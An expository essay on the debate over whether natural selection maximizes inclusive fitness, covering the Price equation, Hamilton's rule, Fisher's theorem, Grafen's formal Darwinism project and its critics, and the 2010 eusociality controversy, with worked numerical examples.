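# Does natural selection maximize inclusive fitness? The debate among evolutionary biologists and philosophers

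## What it would mean for natural selection to maximize fitness

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common when their carriers leave more offspring than others do. Over many generations it has produced organisms that look well designed for surviving and breeding. Biologists often describe these organisms as if they made choices, for example as if a bird calculated how many eggs would bring the most young to adulthood and laid that number. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction, build much of their research on that description. Many of them think the quantity being maximized is inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effects on its relatives as well as on itself. Population geneticists, who study mathematically how the genetic make-up of populations changes, mostly doubt that selection generally maximizes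 fitness or anything else. The two groups disagree partly about proofs and facts, and partly because "maximize" is used for several different claims.

### Gene variants, fitness and the Price equation

A gene often exists in several variants, or alleles. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, so an individual can have none, one or two copies of a given variant. The individual's personal frequency of the variant, p, is 0, 1/2 or 1, and the average of p over all individuals is the variant's frequency in the population.

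Fitness, w, is an individual's expected number of offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a probabilistic disposition, so a fit organism may still, through bad luck, never reproduce. The expected number is itself a simplification, because variation in the number of offspring also affects how fast a line grows. A line whose members have two offspring every year grows fourfold in two years, while a line that alternates between one and three has the same average but grows only threefold.

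The link between fitness and genetic change is an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. In its simple form it reads

Δp = Cov(w, p) / w̄

where Δp is the change in the variant's frequency over one generation, w̄ is the mean fitness, and the covariance is positive when carriers of the variant tend to have above-average fitness. Frank (1997), in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis*, derives it in a few lines. Each parent's share of the next generation is proportional to w/w̄, so the new average of p is the old one with every parent weighted by w/w̄, and the difference between the two averages is the covariance divided by w̄. The full equation has a further term for imperfect transmission, such as mutation, which the simple form leaves out.

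Suppose half the individuals in an asexual population carry a variant and have three offspring each, while the other half have one each. Mean fitness is 2, the covariance between carrying the variant and fitness is 0.5, and the variant's frequency rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 1/2 to 3/4. The equation holds whether mean fitness goes up or down.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

A bird that gives an alarm call helps others at its own risk, because the call draws the predator's attention to the caller. William Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, explained how a variant that causes such behaviour can spread despite the danger to its carrier. Relatives tend to carry copies of the same variants, so a variant can gain through the offspring of the relatives its carrier helps.

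Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness starts with the offspring an individual actually produces and removes the effects of its social environment, both harmful and beneficial. It then adds the individual's own effects on the reproduction of others, each multiplied by r, the individual's relatedness to the recipient. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to share the actor's genetic variants. It is 1 for a clone, 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin.

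How much to strip away is a point on which readers still differ. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, hold that only the effects of partners' unusual behaviour should go, meaning behaviour that departs from the population average. Where nobody normally helps, that removes all help received. Where every young animal competes for a place to breed, the ordinary level of competition stays in the account, because everyone faces it alike. In symbols, they write inclusive fitness as

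w̄ + (β₀ + β₁r)Δz

Here Δz is the amount by which the actor's behaviour exceeds the average, β₀ is the effect of each extra unit on the actor's own reproduction, and β₁ is its effect on the recipient's.

An act of help lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises the recipient's by b, so β₀ = −c and β₁ = b. The act raises inclusive fitness when rb − c is positive, which gives Hamilton's rule that selection favours a social behaviour when rb > c. If a helper gives up one expected offspring (c = 1) so that a full sibling (r = 1/2) has three more (b = 3), rb is 1.5, which exceeds c, and helping spreads. If the recipient is a half-sibling (r = 1/4), rb is 0.75, and helping does not spread.

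Hamilton reached this result by dividing every effect on a relative into two portions. A fraction r of the sibling's gain goes to copies of the helper's own genes. The rest goes to genes in the proportions already present in the population, so it slows the change in gene frequencies without altering its direction. Hamilton originally stated the rule as a ratio, with the recipient's gain divided by the helper's loss having to exceed 1/r. In the example the ratio is 3 and the threshold for full siblings is 2. Hamilton therefore remarked that an animal in the model would die to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins. In the companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), Hamilton wrote that under this principle individuals will seem to value their neighbours' fitness against their own according to relatedness.

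Hamilton also made two claims about maximization that are easily confused. The first is about a population average. In a model with random mating and effects that add up, Hamilton proved that mean inclusive fitness always increases when individuals only confer benefits on their neighbours. When they may also do harm, the proof showed only that each generation's change is in a direction that increases the mean, and the change may overshoot. The second claim, about individuals, is that species should evolve so that "each organism appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness".

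### Birch's four claims

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2015) classifies claims that selection maximizes fitness by whose fitness they concern and by whether they describe evolution's equilibria or its direction of change. An equilibrium is a state in which gene frequencies no longer change, and it is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. A phenotype is an organism's observable form or behaviour.

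| | At equilibrium | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Population mean fitness | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably drives a population towards greater mean fitness |
| Individual fitness | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the phenotype that maximizes its own fitness among the feasible options | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably drives a population towards the point where every organism has such a phenotype |

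The top row comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright's 1932 picture of populations climbing the hills of an "adaptive landscape" whose height is mean fitness. The bottom row draws more on economics, where a person picks the best option available. The columns are also independent. A population might climb steadily but stop below the summit, or it might stay at a summit once there, though selection seldom brings it that far.

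### Why mean fitness can fall

In the simplest genetic models, mean fitness rises and peaks at stable equilibria. These models assume one gene, random mating, differences only in survival, and fitnesses that do not depend on how common each type is. A small game shows what happens when fitnesses do depend on how common each type is.

Individuals meet in random pairs. Each has a base fitness of 2. Helping reduces the helper's fitness by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and offspring inherit their parent's behaviour. If a fraction x of the population helps, a helper's expected fitness is 1 + 3x and a non-helper's is 2 + 3x. Non-helpers always have an advantage of 1, so they spread until no helpers remain. Mean fitness is 2 + 2x, which is 4 when all help and 2 when none do. Selection alone therefore takes the population to a stable equilibrium where mean fitness is as low as it can be.

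Yet no individual at that equilibrium could do better by helping. Against a partner that does not help, refusing yields 2 and helping yields 1. Against a helper, refusing yields 5 and helping yields 4. Each non-helper is therefore making its best reply to what the others do, so the population is at what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Hamilton's rule also implies that helping is not favoured, since partners paired at random have r = 0 and rb cannot exceed c. If full siblings are paired instead, the same payoffs favour helping, and the mean rises from 2 to 4.

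Even the claim that selection raises a population's mean inclusive fitness depends on how help received is counted. If all of it is excluded, as in Hamilton's wording, a helper in the random pairs has an inclusive fitness of 1 and a non-helper 2, so the mean rises as helpers disappear. Wild and West's baseline includes the average help received, which makes mean inclusive fitness equal to mean fitness, so it falls as helpers disappear.

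Natural selection can fail to maximize mean fitness even without social behaviour. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran examined a model with two loci (gene positions on the chromosomes) in which every genotype has a fixed fitness. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, reports that Moran proved that mean fitness depends on more than the frequencies of the gene variants, that populations do not in general settle where mean fitness is stationary, and that mean fitness may drop from one generation to the next.

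Mean fitness can fall because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. In a simple example, organisms have a single copy of each of two genes, one with variants A and a, the other with B and b. Those with AB or ab have fitness 4, and the mixed types have fitness 2. If the population starts as half AB and half ab, half of all random matings join the two types, and if the genes assort independently, half the young of those matings are mixed. A quarter of the next generation then has fitness 2, and the mean drops from 4 to 3.5, though all four variants are as common as before. Moran's model is more elaborate, but mean fitness falls in it for the same reason.

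### Fisher's fundamental theorem

These examples seem to contradict the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher announced in 1930. According to the theorem, the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness should never fall. For four decades geneticists thought the theorem held only under special conditions, if at all.

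Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that the theorem is exactly true and that everyone had misread it. On Price's reading, Fisher was describing only part of the change in mean fitness. Each variant has an average effect, given by the slope of the straight line that best predicts individuals' fitness from the variants they carry. The partial change is how much mean fitness would change if those effects stayed at their present values while gene frequencies changed as they actually do. In a model with separate generations, it equals the additive genetic variance (the variance in fitness that the line accounts for) divided by mean fitness. Warren Ewens brought this reading into mainstream population genetics in 1989, and Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, illustrated it with a model of how many eggs birds lay.

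In the helping game, when half the population helps, mean fitness is 3 and helpers' frequency falls by 1/12, according to the Price equation. Helping has an average effect of −1 on the helper's fitness, so the loss of helpers raises mean fitness by 1/12. This increase is Fisher's partial change, and it equals the variance of 1/4 divided by the mean fitness of 3. But everyone also receives less help, which lowers mean fitness by 1/4, so the total change is −1/6.

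Price found the corrected theorem disappointing. Selection improves a population's fitness for the conditions of a moment ago, but those conditions then change, so mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". Competition alone can change the conditions. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, imagines a habitat that holds two million individuals, half of an ancestral type and half of a new type with 70 per cent greater fitness. The ancestral type falls to 740,740 and the new type rises to 1,259,260. Once the ancestral type has gone, each remaining individual only replaces itself, so mean fitness is 1.

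Birch denies that the theorem can still support the idea that selection pushes mean fitness upwards while other forces push back. Selection changes gene frequencies, which often changes the average effects of the variants, so the part that Fisher set aside includes consequences of selection. In the game, help becomes scarce because selection has removed the helpers. One could restrict the claim to selection "in a constant genic environment", counting gene frequencies as part of the environment. Birch replies that the restricted claim is empty in the cases that raised the problem, because in those cases selection cannot act without altering that environment.

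Steven Frank takes the opposite view and treats the partial change as the direct effect of selection. The biologist Alan Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends that reading by splitting the total change into three components. The first is Fisher's partial change, the second arises when genes combine in ways the straight line does not capture, and the third arises when the fitness of a genotype changes from one year to the next. Grafen tests the second component by supposing that all genotypes are equally fit, so that there is no selection. In a self-fertilizing plant, the number of individuals with two different variants of a gene still halves every generation, which can shift a trait such as average height. Selection therefore cannot have caused the shift. Grafen excludes the third component by arguing that selection acts on present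 differences, whatever their later consequences.

Grafen applies the split to the hawk-dove game, in which hawks fight over a resource and doves give way. Population size is held constant, so mean fitness stays at 1. When hawks make up a tenth of the population, Fisher's component of the change in mean fitness is +0.001677, which reflects the selection that is still spreading hawks. The year-to-year component cancels it exactly, so the total change is zero.

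That is a good argument for the theorem's usefulness, and the test with equal fitnesses is hard to answer. The argument is weaker against Birch's point about feedback, because whether the loss of help in the helping game counts as an effect of selection or of a worsened environment depends largely on how we choose to assign causes. On either reading, the population in the game still goes from 4 to 2. Grafen explicitly leaves fitness maximization aside in this paper.

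### Organisms as if maximizing

The helping game does not refute the claims about individuals, but genetics raises other problems for them. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria, those with two copies suffer severe anaemia, and those with none lack the protection. Selection keeps both variants in the population, so each generation includes people with the less fit combinations. The population can therefore be at a stable equilibrium while many individuals fall short of the best phenotype. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared such states to the temporary stops of a streetcar, because later mutations may remove the genetic obstacle and let the population move on to a Nash equilibrium. Birch accepts this only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the genetics is flexible enough, and theory alone cannot guarantee these conditions.

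The later dispute is mostly about a claim of this individual kind, called as-if maximization, which says that organisms behave as though they were choosing, from the options open to them, the one that maximizes some quantity. The organisms need no conscious aim, and biologists apply the idea to plants and bacteria as readily as to apes. Wild and West call it a very useful approximation, and in its most general version the quantity is inclusive fitness. Grafen has tried to derive it from the Price equation. Field biologists commonly start from it. In a passage Birch quotes from the 2012 edition of their textbook *An Introduction to Behavioural Ecology*, Nicholas Davies, John Krebs and Stuart West write: "Individuals should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness." They use the idea to build models in which the researcher lists the behaviours open to an animal, works out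 which would maximize its fitness, and compares the answer with what the animal does.

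## Grafen's attempt to prove that organisms act as if maximizing inclusive fitness

In 1999 Grafen proposed what became the "formal Darwinism project", an attempt to prove the assumption that behavioural ecologists start from. It aims to prove theorems that connect the equations for changing gene frequencies with the mathematics economists use to describe the best choice among options. Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, proved the first such theorems for organisms that do not affect one another's reproduction. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, extended them to social behaviour.

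Grafen's claim is about individuals, and *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen 2008) argues that models in which mean fitness falls are irrelevant to it. Mean fitness depends on the genotype frequencies of a whole population, whereas a biologist who asks how tall a plant should grow is comparing possible phenotypes of one plant.

An optimization program expresses such a question formally as a set of possible phenotypes and a maximand that ranks them. One of Grafen's examples is an animal that can eat or hide. Hiding yields 0.9. Eating yields 1.05 if no predator is near, but an average of 0.84 if one is, because the predator catches one eater in five. Hiding is therefore better only when the chance that the predator is near exceeds 5/7. Suppose the reeds rustle loudly half the time, and the predator is near nine times in ten when they do and one time in ten when they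 do not. A deaf animal does best by always eating, for an average of 0.945. An animal that can hear does best by hiding when the rustling is loud and eating otherwise, for an average of 0.9645. It acts as if it knew the probabilities and revised them correctly on hearing the reeds. The theorems are meant to show when real animals solve such a program, since writing it down does not imply that any do.

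### From effects received to effects caused

The 2006 argument adds social effects to the Price equation. In a simplified version, where everyone has the same number of copies of each gene, individual j's number of offspring is

w_j = 1 + Σ_i b_ij

where b_ij is the effect of individual i on j's reproduction, and i may be j itself. If meiosis (the cell division that makes eggs and sperm) is fair, the Price equation's term for imperfect transmission averages zero. In a population of N individuals, the expected change in a variant's frequency is then given by

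w̄Δp = (1/N) Σ_j Σ_i (p_j − p̄) b_ij

Each effect counts according to how far the recipient's personal frequency of the variant, p_j, departs from the population average, p̄.

This sum groups effects by the individual that receives them. To find out what an organism should do, Grafen regroups them by the individual that causes them. The recipient's departure from the average, p_j − p̄, becomes r times the actor's departure, r(p_i − p̄), plus whatever is left over. Collecting the terms for each actor gives

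w̄Δp = Cov(p_i, b_ii + Σ_{j≠i} r b_ij) + leftover

The sum inside the covariance is Hamilton's inclusive fitness without the baseline, and Grafen calls it the target of selection.

The equation is true for any r, because a larger first term means a smaller leftover. The argument therefore depends on finding values of r that make the leftover, which Grafen calls the Hamilton residual, negligible. For example, if organisms have one copy of each gene and half of them carry a variant for helping, a carrier's p is 1, which is 1/2 above the average. Its full siblings carry the variant with probability 3/4, so their p is on average 1/4 above the population average. If the carrier gives up one offspring so that a sibling has three more, the effects grouped by recipient contribute −1 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/4 = 1/4. Grouped by actor, with r = 1/2, they contribute (−1 + 1/2 × 3) × 1/2, which is also 1/4, so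 the residual is zero.

Biologists can obtain r from ancestry, as Hamilton did. The residual then averages zero, and r is the same for all genes with the same pattern of inheritance, but the method works only for fairly close kin and when selection is weak. They can also calculate r from everyone's actual genes and actions, by dividing the recipients' average departure from the population mean by the actors' average departure. The residual is then exactly zero, except in rare cases where the actors' average equals the population's, which makes the divisor zero. Grafen regards this exactness as partly a weakness. If a gift of food happens to help one recipient more than another because food is scarce nearby, the method treats the difference in benefit as a difference in relatedness.

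The maximand also accounts for chance. Grafen divides an individual's effects in each possible situation by the mean fitness in that situation, then averages the results over all situations. An extra offspring therefore counts twice as much in a year when the average individual has one offspring as in a year when the average is two.

### The four links

Two definitions connect this equation to an optimization program. Suppose every individual had a number that its offspring would inherit, as if a gene had assigned it, though no such gene need exist. There is scope for selection if we would expect the average of at least one such number to change by the next generation. There is potential for positive selection, relative to a set of phenotypes, if the set contains a phenotype that selection would have favoured if an individual had had it.

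With inclusive fitness as the maximand, Grafen proves four links:

1. If every individual has an optimal phenotype, there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection.
2. If all individuals do equally well but not as well as they could, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential for positive selection.
3. If some individuals do better than others, there is scope for selection, and the expected change in each variant's frequency equals its covariance with the inclusive fitness that individuals attain.
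4. If there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection, every individual has an optimal phenotype.

The proofs are short once the terms are defined, and Grafen concedes that the links may look obvious. The proofs are interesting because they hold for any number of genes, however these combine to produce the phenotype, and because the same maximand applies to every trait. Grafen infers that selection should shape an animal's liver, heart and brain as if they had a common goal. Applying Hamilton's rule to one behaviour at a time would not guarantee this, because different behaviours might involve different values of r. The inference covers only genes that have the same pattern of inheritance and the same relatednesses, so genes on the Y chromosome, for example, have their own maximand.

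### What the proof assumes

Grafen's argument depends most on additivity, the assumption that the effects of different individuals on one recipient simply add up. Without it, the regrouping fails. Grafen says this assumption is generally unrealistic. He also assumes actor's control, meaning that the size of an effect depends only on the actor's phenotype and not, for instance, on how well the recipient can use the help.

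Every individual must also face the same problem, with the same options and the same expected payoffs, though their actual payoffs may differ by chance. Grafen uses a hypothetical insect to show how easily social interactions break this condition. A female can raise two daughters alone or help her sister raise four instead of two. If she values her sister's offspring at 3/4 of her own, she gives up 2 and gains 1.5, so she does better not to help. This can change if the value of two more daughters depends on how many the sister already has. Suppose that sisters start nests together, and that groups of four succeed 60 per cent of the time and groups of two only 10 per cent. Counted in successful nests, she gives up 0.1 and gains 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.375, so she does better to help.

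The proof also excludes frequency dependence, so it does not cover contests like the hawk-dove game. Birch describes a workaround suggested by Andy Gardner and John Welch in 2011, which treats the current make-up of the population as part of everyone's environment. However, a phenotype that is optimal now may then not be optimal a generation later. Finally, the proof assumes fair meiosis, non-overlapping generations and no mutation, though Grafen expects that a realistic, low mutation rate would change little.

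### Two awkward populations

The links allow a stable equilibrium at which most individuals lack the best phenotype, as the sickle-cell variant shows. Suppose, for illustration, that people without the variant have a fitness of 0.9, people with one copy 1, and people with two copies 0.2. Selection then holds the variant at a frequency of 1/9, where it and the ordinary variant do equally well on average. Only about a fifth of people have one copy, which gives the best phenotype. There is scope for selection, because a score of 1 for people with exactly one copy and 0 for everyone else would covary with fitness, although no actual gene marks the people with one copy. There is also potential for positive selection, because a new variant that gave resistance to malaria without anaemia would spread.

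Now suppose that everyone starts with one copy of the ordinary variant, A, and one copy of the sickle-cell variant, B. Everyone has the best phenotype, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection. Random mating then produces a generation that is 25 per cent AA, 50 per cent AB and 25 per cent BB. With the fitnesses above, selection in that generation cuts the frequency of B from 50 per cent to about 39 per cent, and it keeps falling towards 1/9. At that frequency, most people do not have the best phenotype.

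Grafen's links are true of both the sickle-cell equilibrium and the all-AB population. Birch concludes that the absence of scope and potential is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium. The sickle-cell equilibrium is stable but does not meet this condition, while the all-AB population meets it but is not stable. The links therefore do not show that organisms are optimal at stable equilibria, which is what a behavioural ecologist would like to know.

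One might reply, with Hammerstein, that the sickle-cell equilibrium is temporary and that a better mutation will eventually arrive. Birch answers that Grafen can't use this defence because his proof excludes mutation. The answer is fair even if a little mutation would hardly disturb the links, because the defence needs mutation to remove the genetic obstacle, and the proof doesn't show that it will.

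Birch also denies that the links show that selection moves populations towards optimal phenotypes. In games like rock-paper-scissors, each type spreads at the expense of another in an endless cycle. That example involves frequency dependence, so it counts only against the extended version of the project. The all-AB population supports the same conclusion within Grafen's own assumptions.

Grafen had raised both kinds of difficulty in 2002, illustrating the second with a mixture of AA and BB individuals, all optimal, that mate and produce inferior AB young. Grafen argues that selection builds design by changing gene frequencies, and that reshuffling genes into new combinations contributes nothing to design, though it matters to a full account of a population's genetics. In 2008 Grafen conceded that the links do not state when optimality should be expected, "nor even whether that is to be expected",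 but suggested that equilibria are probably at or near it much of the time. In the 2014 overview *The formal Darwinism project in outline*, which Birch quotes, Grafen allowed that the awkward cases may "call into question the meaning and value of the links", but still wrote of "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization".

### Whether the links support behavioural ecology

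That expectation needs support from outside the proof. The philosophers Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point out that behavioural ecologists make two empirical assumptions: that development does not severely limit the phenotypes available to selection, and that genetics will not keep the best phenotype from taking over. The selection-optimality links would hold even if both assumptions were usually false.

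Grafen's 2014 overview described cases like sickle-cell as exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte ask on what grounds, since genes often interact in their effects. The success of behavioural ecology might be evidence that such cases are rare, but then that success, rather than the links, would justify assuming that organisms act as if maximizing fitness. Grafen also suggested that biologists' needs could be met where the links hold substantively. A link holds only trivially when its "if" clause is false. But in any population, exactly one of the first three links has a true "if" clause, so the other two hold trivially, whether or not fitness is maximized.

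Okasha and Paternotte also question the definition of scope for selection. If the definition covered only genes present in the population, there would be no scope for selection at the sickle-cell equilibrium, even though individuals differ in fitness, and part of the third link would be false. They observe that the 2014 version of the link omits that part and keeps only the covariance statement. They see more promise in using the links as axioms that any measure of fitness must satisfy. Any two maximands that satisfy the covariance statement can differ only by a constant, so the links leave little room for different measures of fitness.

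### Whether the proof works for relatives

The biologists Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, accept much of Grafen's argument for traits such as spiders' webs, where other members of the species can be ignored. They doubt that it succeeds for social behaviour, which inclusive fitness was invented to explain.

Their first complaint is about additivity. Hamilton's rule can work when only the small effects of genetic differences add up, but Grafen needs the effects of whole behaviours to add up. In a standard model of altruism, an individual sacrifices itself with probability z, and its expected number of offspring is proportional to (1 − z)(1 + az′), where z′ is its neighbour's probability of self-sacrifice and a measures the benefit. The effects multiply, because an individual that has died gains nothing from its neighbour's sacrifice. This is a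 case of synergy, in which two actions together have a different result from the sum of their separate effects. Selection on small changes in z comes to rest at

z = (ar − 1) / (a(1 + r))

For siblings with a = 4, this is 1/6. One can construct a quantity, r log(1 + az) + log(1 − z), that is greatest at that point. (The paper has a minus sign before the second logarithm, but the solution requires a plus.) Lehmann and Rousset find no clear biological meaning in it. An organism could be described as maximizing this quantity, but that would not help anyone understand the organism.

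A more damaging objection concerns the test for potential selection, in which Grafen changes one individual's behaviour and asks whether a variant found only in that individual would spread. Suppose the new behaviour leaves the individual with one fewer offspring and a sibling with three more. No sibling carries the variant, so the help adds no copies of it, and the variant declines. Hamilton's rule implies that the variant would spread, because the rule assumes that when a gene changes one individual's behaviour, relatives who share the gene change theirs too. Grafen's formula keeps r at 1/2 for this test, although r calculated from actual genes would be about zero for a variant with one carrier. Lehmann and Rousset conclude that the problem has to be redefined before the test can identify behaviour that mutants cannot displace.

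They also object that Grafen's r, when calculated from actual genes, depends on how variants are distributed among the parents. The model does not determine that distribution, so the maximand may change from one generation to the next. Grafen had defended working with such partial information, arguing that the results are exact within their scope and that a fuller model was very unlikely to yield a different maximand. This is a good answer for one generation of change, but it does not help predict the equilibrium that evolution will reach.

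### What Lehmann and Rousset proved in 2020

Grafen later moved towards these critics' position. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept the technical difficulties of a fully general proof and defend inclusive fitness as an approximation. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* endorses judging maximization by how well a rare mutant does against the established strategy, an idea it traces to Rousset. The established strategy is stable if no such mutant spreads better than it does.

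Lehmann and Rousset (2020), in *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?*, proved a theorem of this kind for populations divided into classes, such as age groups or the sexes. If no mutant can invade the population, meaning that every deviating mutant eventually dies out, then the established behaviour of each class maximizes that class's inclusive fitness, given what everyone else is doing. This holds whether selection is weak or strong.

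The inclusive fitness in the general theorem, however, is an average over all carriers of a mutant in a class, not a property of any one individual. It depends on the circumstances carriers tend to be in, which depend in turn on what earlier carriers did. For instance, if a mutant makes its carriers stay near their birthplace, later carriers will have more relatives around them. Since no individual controls what its ancestors did, we cannot use the general theorem to picture each organism as maximizing an inclusive fitness of its own.

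Under weak selection, where mutants differ only slightly from the established type, this influence of earlier generations is small enough to ignore. Lehmann and Rousset show that each individual then appears to maximize its own inclusive fitness when all the others do the same. This result is a first-order approximation. It describes populations that mutants cannot invade, but it does not imply that evolution will produce such populations.

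## Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson against inclusive fitness, and the replies

In eusocial species, such as ants, termites and some bees and wasps, workers give up their own reproduction to help others reproduce. Hamilton's theory explained this sacrifice as kin selection, since the workers are related to the young they raise. The entomologist Edward O. Wilson was once one of the theory's main proponents (Woodford 2019, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*). But in 2010 he and two mathematical biologists, Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita, argued in *Nature* that biologists did not need the theory.

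In *The evolution of eusociality*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) objected that inclusive fitness requires assumptions that seldom hold: individuals interact in pairs, selection is weak, fitness effects add up, and populations have special structures. They wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". They preferred "standard natural selection theory", meaning models that follow gene frequencies in a precisely described population, and called it a "simpler and superior approach". They judged that four decades of work on inclusive fitness had produced meagre results.

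Their alternative model starts with a solitary insect whose young all leave to breed. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, describe its simplest version, in which offspring are genetically identical to their mother. A genetic variant makes each carrier stay as a worker with probability q, and equations track the numbers of solitary insects and of colonies of each size. In the main example, a queen with fewer than two workers produces young at a rate of 0.5 and dies at a rate of 0.1. With two or more workers, her birth rate is 4 and her death rate is 0.01. At these rates the variant spreads for some values of q, but it fails if the birth rate with help is lower.

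Nowak and colleagues concluded that eusociality is hard to evolve even when it brings large advantages. They also concluded that relatedness is a consequence of social life rather than its cause, and that workers are like "robots" built by the queen, with no separate interests for selection to act on.

### The replies of 2011

*Nature* published five replies in March 2011. The longest, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011), had 137 signatories, including Grafen, Lehmann, Rousset and Okasha. They argued that inclusive fitness does not compete with standard theory, because biologists derive it from population genetics. They also held that later work had removed the need for all the supposedly necessary assumptions, and that inclusive fitness is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself".

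Abbot and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from sex allocation, the division of a parent's investment between sons and daughters. Inclusive fitness theory predicts, for example, that this division should change when related males compete for mates. According to Abbot and colleagues, the theory has explained up to 96 per cent of the variance in sex ratios across species and up to 66 per cent within species, whereas the average study in ecology and evolution explains 5.4 per cent. They added that eusociality has evolved only in monogamous lineages, and that Hamilton had already made the 2010 model's one prediction, that offspring will help a monogamous mother if the benefit is large enough.

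The other four replies were shorter. Jacobus Boomsma and colleagues argued that eusociality has arisen only in families of full siblings, where a helper is as closely related to its mother's young as to its own. Joan Strassmann and colleagues left the argument over modelling methods to theorists, but rejected the charge that kin selection had been unproductive. Régis Ferrière and Richard Michod argued that inclusive fitness follows from standard models of selection and does not compete with them. Edward Allen Herre and William Wcislo argued that the 2010 paper neglected and misdescribed the halictid bees, a family with both solitary and social species.

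In *Nowak et al. reply*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2011) conceded a minor error about how bees feed their young, but little else. They wrote that there is "no support for the claim that evolution maximizes inclusive fitness." They denied having called relatedness unimportant and described it as one aspect of population structure, whose effects, they said, standard models already capture. They knew of no study that had calculated inclusive fitness exactly for an animal population and then tested the result. They also wrote that population genetics alone can explain sex ratios.

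Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson's answer on sex ratios is weak. Another method might have yielded the same predictions, but biologists derived them from inclusive fitness theory, and many proved accurate. This is strong evidence against calling the theory's results "meagre", but it doesn't show that the theory is exact or that any animal maximizes its inclusive fitness.

### The 2010 model with relatedness varied

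In Nowak and colleagues' model, every worker helped its own mother, so they could not use it to test whether relatedness matters. Liao and colleagues therefore let the young mix between nests before deciding whether to stay. Each ended up in its own mother's nest with probability r and otherwise in a random nest, which makes r the relatedness between a helper and its queen. The lower r was, the higher the queen's birth rate with help had to be for eusociality to evolve. At r = 0, eusociality did not evolve even when help multiplied her birth rate by 1,000.

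To test the comparison with robots, Liao and colleagues modelled a case in which the queen's genes determined whether the young in her nest stayed. Eusociality then evolved much more easily, and low relatedness made it easier still, because a queen loses less by keeping another queen's young from breeding. Under many conditions, selection favoured staying when the queen's genes controlled the outcome and leaving when the young's own genes did. Queens and workers can therefore have conflicting interests, except when r = 1.

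Liao and colleagues found that how hard it was for eusociality to evolve depended on the assumption that a single worker is useless. When one worker gave half the benefit of two, eusociality could evolve if the queen's birth rate rose threefold, rather than eightfold as in the original example. They also tried a version in which help did not affect the queen's death rate and the young left once the colony was full. Each of two workers gave up a birth rate of 0.5, so by inclusive fitness they should break even if together they raised the queen's rate from 0.5 to 1.5. In the model, eusociality was favoured at 1.6 but not at 1.5.

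Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, replied that these variations were hypothetical and that Liao and colleagues had not analysed them with inclusive fitness theory. They also explained that the 2010 claim concerned species with equally high relatedness, where other factors must determine which become eusocial. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, answered that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule, since if r is the same in every species, only b and c can explain the difference. On that reading, the 2010 claim hardly denies that relatedness is a cause.

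### A case of synergy

The general argument against inclusive fitness does not depend on the insect model. It involves three questions that synergy complicates and that both sides often confused with one another: whether Hamilton's rule predicts how gene frequencies change, whether an individual has an inclusive fitness at all, and whether organisms act as if maximizing it.

Suppose that animals hunt in pairs. A helper gives up c = 1.5 offspring and its partner gains b = 2. If both help, each gains a further d = 2, because two hunters catch more than twice as much as one. Relatedness is 1/4, so a partner is certain to share the individual's type with probability r and is otherwise a random member of the population. When a fraction p of the population helps, a helper's partner helps with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a non-helper's partner with probability (1 − r)p. Subtracting a non-helper's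 expected fitness from a helper's shows that helping spreads when

−c + rb + d(r + (1 − r)p) > 0

Here rb − c is −1, so Hamilton's rule, applied to these payoffs, implies that helping never spreads. But the full expression is −0.5 + 1.5p, so helping spreads once more than a third of the population helps.

David Queller showed in 1992 how to keep the form rb > c by redefining b and c. His regression version uses the linear formula that best predicts individuals' fitness from their own behaviour and their partners'. The weight on the partner's behaviour is b, and the weight on the individual's own, with its sign reversed, is c. Each weight includes part of the synergy, and the size of that part depends on how common helpers are. In the hunting example, b becomes 2.4 + 1.2p and c becomes 1.1 − 1.2p.

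| Frequency of helpers | b | c | rb | Helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.52 | 0.98 | 0.63 | declines |
| 0.33 | 2.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | is neutral |
| 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | spreads |
| 0.95 | 3.54 | −0.04 | 0.89 | spreads |

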